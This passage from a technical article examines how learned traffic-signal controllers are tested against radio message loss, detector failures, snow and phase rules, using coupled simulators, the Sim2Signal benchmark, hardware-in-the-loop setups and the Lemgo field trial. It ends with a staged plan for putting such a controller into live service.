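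This method leaves out cars that never get a message through, so it overestimates the ratio where reception is worst. A test car that logs everything it sends gives a better figure. Engineers should drive it along every approach, in the busiest hour and behind a truck, and record the longest gaps and the slowest messages as well as the averages.

Published research is a poor substitute for such measurements. Du and colleagues reviewed connected-vehicle research and found that all the network-wide studies used simulation, because field studies would cost too much.

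The share of vehicles with radios is also far below the values that most simulations use. Around 2021, New York City's connected-vehicle pilot equipped about 3,000 vehicles in a city with roughly two million registered, or 0.15%. At that share, a queue of ten cars has a 98.5% chance of sending no reports. A signal that needs reports from 20% of vehicles would require more than 100 times as many radios. In one simulation that Du and colleagues reviewed, intersection crash risk fell only when at least 40% of vehicles had radios, automatic braking and lane keeping.

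Other parts of the control loop have better measurements. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) reports timings of commands sent to a commercial signal controller. *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (Müller, 2024) describes the equipment at a signal with a learned controller on a street in Lemgo, Germany. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors, a quarter of which sent no data.

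| Condition | Usual values in simulation | Values from real equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reporting | 1 to 100% | About 0.15% in New York's pilot |
| Message loss | None, or 10 to 50% in fault tests | Outages on a camera link in Lemgo, no rate published |
| Delay in the control software | None | 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds on average |
| Reply from the signal controller | Immediate | 7.5 milliseconds for one recorded command |
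| Detectors sending no data | None, or 5 to 70% in Sim2Signal | 25% of freeway detectors |

The working freeway detectors were also missing 29% of their measurements on average. A city that plans to fall back on detectors when radio fails should therefore check them first. The Lemgo link connected cameras to the signal cabinet, so its outages don't indicate how many vehicle messages would get through.

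### Simulating the radio channel with the traffic

On the street, a message's chance of arriving depends on where the car is and how many others are transmitting. A fixed loss rate leaves this out because it gives every message the same chance. Researchers can model the variation by running a traffic simulator and a network simulator together.

SUMO moves the vehicles forward one step and passes their positions to a network simulator such as OMNeT++ or ns-3, which has a simulated radio for each vehicle. Veins is a common framework for linking SUMO to OMNeT++. The network simulator calculates each signal's strength at each receiver, adds noise and overlapping transmissions, and works out which messages arrive and when. The control program receives only those messages, and its decisions change the traffic in SUMO's next step.

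*V2X communication coverage analysis for connected vehicles in intelligent transportation networks* (Bazinas, Gregoriades and colleagues, 2024) used this combination to plan roadside radio units for Xanthi, Greece. The study simulated 1,220 vehicles and 30 units at traffic lights for 4,600 seconds. Forty-seven of the vehicles stopped for five minutes each, as if after an accident, and sent warnings throughout.

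The radios transmitted at 20 milliwatts. With nothing in the way, the signal would be about 11 decibels above the simulated background noise at 400 metres and about 8 decibels above it at 600. A building that weakened the signal by another 10 decibels would leave it about 1 decibel above the noise at 400 metres and about 2 decibels below it at 600.

Bazinas and colleagues varied the communication range from 100 to 600 metres. A longer range let more vehicles and roadside units exchange warnings, but many more messages were lost at 500 and 600 metres, and the researchers recommend 400 metres. They report the number of lost messages, which would grow with the number sent even if each message were equally likely to arrive. The delivery ratio would separate the effect of sending more messages from any drop in the chance that each one arrives.

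Coupling the simulators also lets researchers study how congestion and message loss can worsen each other. Suppose 200 cars near a signal send 4.8 megabits per second over a channel that carries 6. Lost reports lead to a badly timed green, and 100 more cars join the queues. The load rises to 7.2 megabits per second, more messages fail, and the next green may be worse. A simulation with a fixed loss rate would miss this feedback, because the longer queue would not change the share of messages lost.

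The Xanthi simulation did not include this feedback loop, because its traffic lights responded to road sensors. To test how a learned controller responds to radio faults, researchers have to feed it only the messages that get through the simulated channel.

A coupled simulation still simplifies a great deal. It may omit buildings or give them the wrong shape, and it treats all radios of one type as identical, although real ones may have badly mounted antennas or old software. Range is also a setting in the Xanthi study, whereas on a street it depends on power, antennas and obstacles. Engineers can check the model by simulating the test car's route and comparing the simulated message losses with those in the car's log.

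They can also replace one simulated radio with a real one. *Observations on OMNeT++ Real-Time Behaviour* (2017) describes a setup in which one simulated car represents a physical device on the bench. When the simulation sends that car a message, a software-controlled radio transmits it over the air to the device. The simulation must run in real time, because a message the computer produces late would look like radio latency. A scheduler slows the simulation when it runs too fast and can stop it when it falls behind.

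### A second simulator in place of the street

Training simulators differ from streets in more than radio communication, and Sim2Signal covers several of the other differences. This is the benchmark whose delay tests showed that predicting the traffic recovers much of the lost travel time. Al Rafi and colleagues again trained each controller in CityFlow and ran it in SUMO, where they changed one part of the control problem at a time. They tested 18 remedies in 33 settings across the same ten road networks, for a total of 3,760 runs.

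Their tests of faulty detectors come closest to simulating missing vehicle reports. In one set, each lane's detector has a fixed chance of reporting zero vehicles for the whole hour. The table shows average travel time at one intersection in Tempe, Arizona. The learned controllers use a deep Q-network.

| Controller | 5% chance of failure (s) | 20% (s) | 50% (s) | 70% (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no remedy | 154 | 154 | 155 | 370 |
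| Learned, randomised training | 204 | 186 | 485 | 815 |
| Learned, with reconstruction | 172 | 168 | 268 | 1,213 |
| Max pressure | 273 | 269 | 401 | 504 |
| Fixed plan | 198 | 198 | 198 | 198 |

Al Rafi and colleagues measure the loss against the training simulator, where trips averaged 143 seconds. Compared with that average, trips under the controller without a remedy took 12 seconds longer at a 50% chance of detector failure and 227 seconds longer at 70%. About 8 seconds of each increase come from the change of simulator, since trips took 151 seconds in SUMO with every detector working. The failures therefore added about 4 seconds at 50% and 219 at 70%, so an engineer who tested only up to 50% would have concluded that the controller hardly needs its detectors.

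The jump probably depends on which detectors failed as well as how many. Each figure for the controller without a remedy comes from a single random draw. At the other four single intersections, its results at 5% and 20% were identical, which suggests that the same lanes had failed. In Cologne, trips were nine seconds shorter at 70% than at 50%. A city can avoid relying on random draws by testing specific failures. With 12 detectors, turning off each one and then each pair takes 78 tests.

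Randomised training made trips longer in Tempe. Each simulated hour of training had its own mix of noise, failed detectors and short detection range. The chance of detector failure varied between 10 and 30%, so the 50% and 70% tests were outside the training range, but trips were also longer at 20%, which was inside it. The controller always trained with several faults at once, so it may have learned to rely too little on working detectors.

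The same randomised training helped against a different fault at the same intersection. When detectors covered only the last 10 metres before the stop line, it cut trip times from 900 seconds to 160. At a quieter intersection in Ingolstadt with the same detector limit, it raised them from 38 seconds to 91. Engineers cannot assume that a remedy that works at one site, or against one fault, will help at another site or against another fault.

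Reconstruction uses a neural network to estimate the correct readings from the faulty ones. It had the lowest median loss of any remedy across the detector faults as a group, and was especially good at removing random errors. In Tempe, large random errors raised travel time to 227 seconds without a remedy but only to 160 seconds with reconstruction. The network has much less information to use when a detector is stuck at zero.

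These failures are more like a truck blocking every report from one lane than like having few vehicles that report. If one car in five has a radio, some reports still arrive from most long queues, but a detector stuck at zero shows an empty lane however long the queue gets.

A city that monitors a live signal only through the controller's own data could record no queue during a severe traffic jam. In the benchmark's test of a single Cologne intersection, the controller with reconstruction served 1,996 vehicles in an hour at a 5% chance of failure. At 70%, it served 1,001 and trips averaged 457 seconds, yet the recorded average queue was zero, probably because the queue figure came from the same failed detectors.

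### Phase rules, drivers and goals

Many training simulators let any phase follow any other. In another test, Al Rafi and colleagues added the ring-and-barrier rules of real US signals after training. Three of the five versions forbade about 43% of phase changes, and the signal held its current phase whenever the controller selected a forbidden change.

This did less harm than most other changes, and the remedies worked more reliably. The best remedy was to train with many random sets of rules and then use a shield that replaced each forbidden request with the controller's next choice. Every controller did better with a shield than without one.

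A further test simulated snow. Cars accelerated at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, braked at 1.5 instead of 4.5, and waited half a second before starting. A standing car then needed almost 11 seconds to travel 27 metres, compared with less than 5 in the normal setting, so each green light served fewer cars.

Snow also creates a safety problem that travel time doesn't measure. By the standard formula, a level road with a 30 mph limit has a yellow of about 3.2 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers 43 metres. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the hardest the snow setting allows, needs 58 metres to stop. A car between 43 and 58 metres from the line when the yellow appears can therefore neither stop in time nor reach the line before red. The simulations kept the same speed limit in snow, although real drivers usually slow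 down.

Randomised training recovered about as much of the lost travel time as most methods that adapt to the new conditions. It needs no data from the street, whereas each adaptive method used 100 simulated hours in SUMO. On a real street, an adaptive controller would be managing traffic for those 100 hours while still adjusting.

Controllers are usually trained to reduce delay, but a city may care about emissions, fairness or safety. In the last set of tests, Al Rafi and colleagues scored controllers by a hidden mix of measures and compared them with one trained directly on that mix. That controller outperformed the others on every network and with every mix.

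One remedy estimates the hidden weights in the cost from test runs. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of queue and conflict scores. If one test controller scores 2 for queues and 5 for conflicts, with a total cost of 11, and another scores 6 and 1, with a total cost of 5, the weights must be 0.5 for queues and 2 for conflicts. Of the three remedies, only this one improved on the original controllers, but its design gave it an advantage because it could keep the original when it found nothing better. CityFlow cannot compute conflicts, so retraining there could reduce them only indirectly, for example by shortening queues.

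Choosing the goal was also difficult. An early fairness measure compared the number of vehicles served on each approach. A controller that jammed the whole intersection scored better than a fair one because it served every approach equally badly. Al Rafi and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

### What a simulated street cannot establish

Both simulators used the same roads, traffic volumes and signal settings, and Al Rafi and colleagues adjusted vehicle behaviour until travel times in the two roughly agreed. They deliberately added most of the remaining differences. A real street also differs from a simulation in ways nobody thought to include, such as a delivery van that double-parks every morning. The tests included no pedestrians, and each changed only one thing, except those that combined detector faults.

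A failure in such a benchmark is more informative than a success. A controller that breaks down when a few detectors fail in SUMO will probably have trouble with similar failures on a street, but if it copes, the result applies only to the change tested.

The benchmark provides even less evidence about safety. SUMO turns would-be collisions at intersections into emergency stops, so Al Rafi and colleagues counted vehicles whose time to collision with the car ahead fell below 1.5 seconds. They did this only in the goal tests, and the count excludes crossing conflicts. The detector tests therefore measured how much traffic slowed but not how much more dangerous it became.

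### Connecting a real signal controller

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real device controls part of a simulation or receives data from it. For traffic signals, the device is usually the controller from a roadside cabinet. The cars are still simulated, but the yellow and red clearance intervals and the communication software are the same as on the street.

The extra effort matters most for complicated signal plans. *Microscopic modeling of traffic signal operations* compared a simulator's built-in signal controller with real hardware and with the controller's software running on a computer. All three gave similar results for fixed-time and simple actuated control, but the built-in version behaved very differently from the other two when the signals switched between timing plans.

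Older hardware tests loaded a complete timing plan into the signal controller. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues built a test in which an outside program chooses phases as the traffic develops, as most learned controllers do. They connected SUMO to an Econolite Cobalt controller made in 2021, in a laboratory cabinet without lamps. Every phase had a minimum green of 3 seconds, a yellow of 3 seconds and a red clearance of 2 seconds.

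The connecting software first checks that the two requested phases may run together, then sends the request to the controller. While the signal changes, the software checks the signal's state ten times a second and drops any new request. Once the requested greens appear, it accepts the next request.

On average, the software processed a request in less than a millisecond, but the whole phase change took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds, almost all of it yellow and red clearance. The requests dropped during that time matter more than the processing speed. CoTV's signal agent makes a decision every second, so with this software it would lose about five decisions each time it changed the phase. A controller trained in a simulator that accepts every request has not been trained to handle these losses.

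The list of permitted phases also shows why a signal needs an independent conflict monitor. The paper prints the list as a grid of zeros and ones and describes a one as a conflict, but the ones mark the eight pairs of phases that can safely run together, such as 2 and 6. The description is probably a mistake, since the tests ran several of those pairs. A program written from it would reject every safe pair and allow phases 2 and 4 to run together, although their traffic crosses.

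The software stops sending requests and waits for a recovery command if the controller misses five replies in a row, if a change takes more than 10 seconds, or if the simulation falls behind the clock five times in a row. This is harmless in the laboratory, but on a street the program would be the only source of requests for green, so the signal might stay in one phase while drivers on the other road waited. A street version would need the automatic hand-over to actuated control described earlier.

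The Minnesota Department of Transportation has built a similar test for max pressure, the written rule that Com-MP extends. Its report, *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), notes that nobody had yet tried the rule on actual US signals.

Neither project included vehicle radios, and Zhang, Zachár and colleagues took their traffic data directly from SUMO. To test the whole loop, engineers could first pass those data through a simulated radio channel, or transmit them to a real roadside unit next to the cabinet.

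Small physical models are another intermediate step. In Duckietown's *Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment*, miniature robot cars drive through model intersections. Researchers ran three signal policies several times each and found the results repeatable. Real motors and sensors introduce faults that a simulator may lack, but the robot cars don't reproduce the behavior of impatient human drivers.

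### A learned signal in Lemgo

Lemgo's learned signal was developed from the simulator and logic unit that Müller and colleagues described in 2021. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), it was the first signal in the world to use reinforcement learning in live traffic. The project ran for 30 months, until August 2022, and received about 1.2 million euros of public money. It was meant to cover ten signals, but equipping them took so much work that only one was finished.

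The existing detectors could not supply the data the controller needed, so the team added cameras and radar. They trained the image software on about 6,400 daytime pictures from 18 camera positions. The software ran on a computer beside the signal controller, and the learned program used its output to request phases. A separate safety layer enforced the signal rules.

The team also blocked some phase changes that were legal and reduced travel time but would have seemed strange to drivers. This strangeness is hard to include in a reward, and the simulated drivers would not have reacted to it.

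The team could not lay new cables to the cameras, so they used two wireless links. The 60 GHz link had outages, while the 5 GHz link was more stable. A learned signal controller can therefore lose its data to a radio fault even if no vehicle has a radio. Müller does not report how often the outages occurred or how the controller responded.

Müller compared the learned controller with the conventional one in nine pairs of periods with similar traffic, at medium or high volumes. Each period lasted from one to several hours. Average travel time was about 10% lower under the learned controller.

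The cameras that measured those travel times could not register cars queuing beyond their view. In the training simulator, the detection areas were only 45 metres long on three approaches, enough for six cars, and 30 metres on the fourth, enough for four. Müller therefore also used Google data from vehicles within 300 metres in each direction, and again found shorter travel times. This is a valuable check because the Google data did not depend on the project's cameras.

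The result is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real signal and reduce delay. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Müller gives an average for the nine comparisons but not how much they varied, and the team selected periods with similar traffic instead of randomly assigning a controller to each day. The reported 10 to 20% cuts in emissions come from simulation.

None of these results measures safety. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023) reports that phases became shorter in light traffic, which the team found more pleasant because it avoided needless waiting. But shorter phases mean more yellows per hour, and each yellow carries some risk of hard braking. Cameras that already track vehicles could also have counted hard braking and vehicles entering on red.

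Fraunhofer IOSB-INA also asked five other German towns what they would need to copy the system. The main obstacles were practical:

- Local authorities and the agencies that approve signals were not ready to assess a learned controller.
- Each intersection would need its own simulation model and training.
- The team had tested the system only with its partners' equipment, while signals in the five towns were up to 29 years old.
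- The controller would need retraining as traffic changed, and the project had not developed a method for this.

Fraunhofer's follow-up, *Project KISLEK*, returned to simulation. From June 2024 to December 2025, it developed a learned controller for linked signals on a busy street in Bremerhaven. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues use a language model with 3 billion parameters as the controller. It is small enough for the kind of chip in a phone, and they report that it works on new road networks without further training.

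### Other trials on the road

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) describes an AI-based signal that began operating at an intersection called The Hub in August 2025. Its sensors track cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Up to ten times a second, the system simulates what would happen next under different timings and picks the best from a list of allowable plans. Time spent at the intersection fell by about 30%.

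That is three times the improvement in Lemgo, but the two figures have different baselines, and a badly timed old signal is easy to improve on. The system also searches through simulations instead of relying only on a trained policy, so its success is weaker evidence for controllers like CoTV. However, its list of allowable plans resembles the fixed limits that a learned controller would need.

The KIVI Projektkonsortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)* describes a test area in Ingolstadt with three busy intersections, where thermal cameras and lidar detect all road users. Like Lemgo and The Hub, the test area relies on roadside sensors, which are the practical choice while so few vehicles send messages. The field results from Lemgo and The Hub therefore do not show how a learned signal controller performs when it depends on vehicle messages.

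The largest road test of learned speed control took place on a highway. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium drove 100 cars with automated speed control among ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A central planner sent the cars target speeds based on traffic further ahead, and each car's controller adjusted its speed to smooth out stop-and-go waves.

The test showed that 100 such cars can operate in public traffic. But spread over an hour on a highway carrying 7,200 vehicles an hour, they would make up only 1.4% of the traffic. Highways also have no traffic signals, so the test provides no evidence about late or wrong signal timing.

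### Introducing a learned signal in stages

A city can limit the risk by giving a learned controller authority gradually. The first stage is shadow running, in which the learned controller receives live data and records the phases it would choose while the existing controller runs the signal. This doesn't affect traffic, so it can last for months and include rain, darkness and public holidays.

During shadow running, engineers can test the data and the software by counting illegal requests, measuring how old the reports are, and working out how often the fallback would have taken over. The link is not ready if this would have happened 40 times a day.

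A test in which the existing controller still runs the signals cannot measure how much delay the learned controller would cause. Suppose the learned controller would have given the side road a green light at 8:00:10, but the existing controller does so at 8:00:25. For those 15 seconds, the learned controller receives data on a queue that it would already have begun to clear. The longer this continues, the less the traffic resembles what the learned controller's own decisions would have produced. Engineers can replay the recorded arrivals in a simulator, but then the result depends on simulated drivers again.

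In the next stage, the learned controller runs the signal for limited hours, for example from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays with an engineer at the site. Before the first live hour, the engineer should unplug the data link and check that actuated control takes over.

The city can then extend the hours and compare the two controllers by choosing one at random for each day. Suppose average delay is 30 seconds, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and falls by 3 seconds under the learned controller. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level, the city needs about 28 days with each controller, or 11 weeks in total if it tests only on weekdays. Comparing days with similar traffic would shorten the trial.

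For every hour of the trial, the city should record:

- delivery ratio, longest gap and slowest message on each approach
- vehicles reporting as a share of vehicles detected
- requests that the signal refused, and hand-overs to actuated control
- average delay and the longest wait on each approach
- hard braking, entries on red and low TTC events.

At least one source of delay and queue measurements should be independent of the controller's own data, because that data can be misleading. In the Cologne result, the recorded queue was zero even though trips took several minutes. A separate camera or travel times from phones would be enough.

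The city also needs to decide in advance when to stop the trial. Suppose cameras usually record four entries on red a day, or 20 in a five-day week. If the city stops the trial when the weekly count reaches 30, chance alone would end it in about 2% of weeks. But if the learned controller raised the true rate by half, to 30 a week, the count would reach the limit in only about half of weeks. Combining counts over several weeks can reveal a smaller increase, but it exposes more drivers to the risk in the meantime. Even one serious event, such as a collision that the signal's timing may have contributed to, should stop the trial until engineers have examined the records.

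Stopping should mean a full rollback, in which the signal returns to actuated control at once and engineers restore the previous software, timing settings and SPaT forecasts together. If they restored only the signal program, approaching cars might still receive forecasts from the learned program.

A new version of the controller should start again in shadow running, even if only its training has changed, because the old version's safety record does not apply to it. The city should also repeat the stages when radio conditions change substantially, for example when a bus company equips its whole fleet with radios, since extra reports can make some controllers perform worse.
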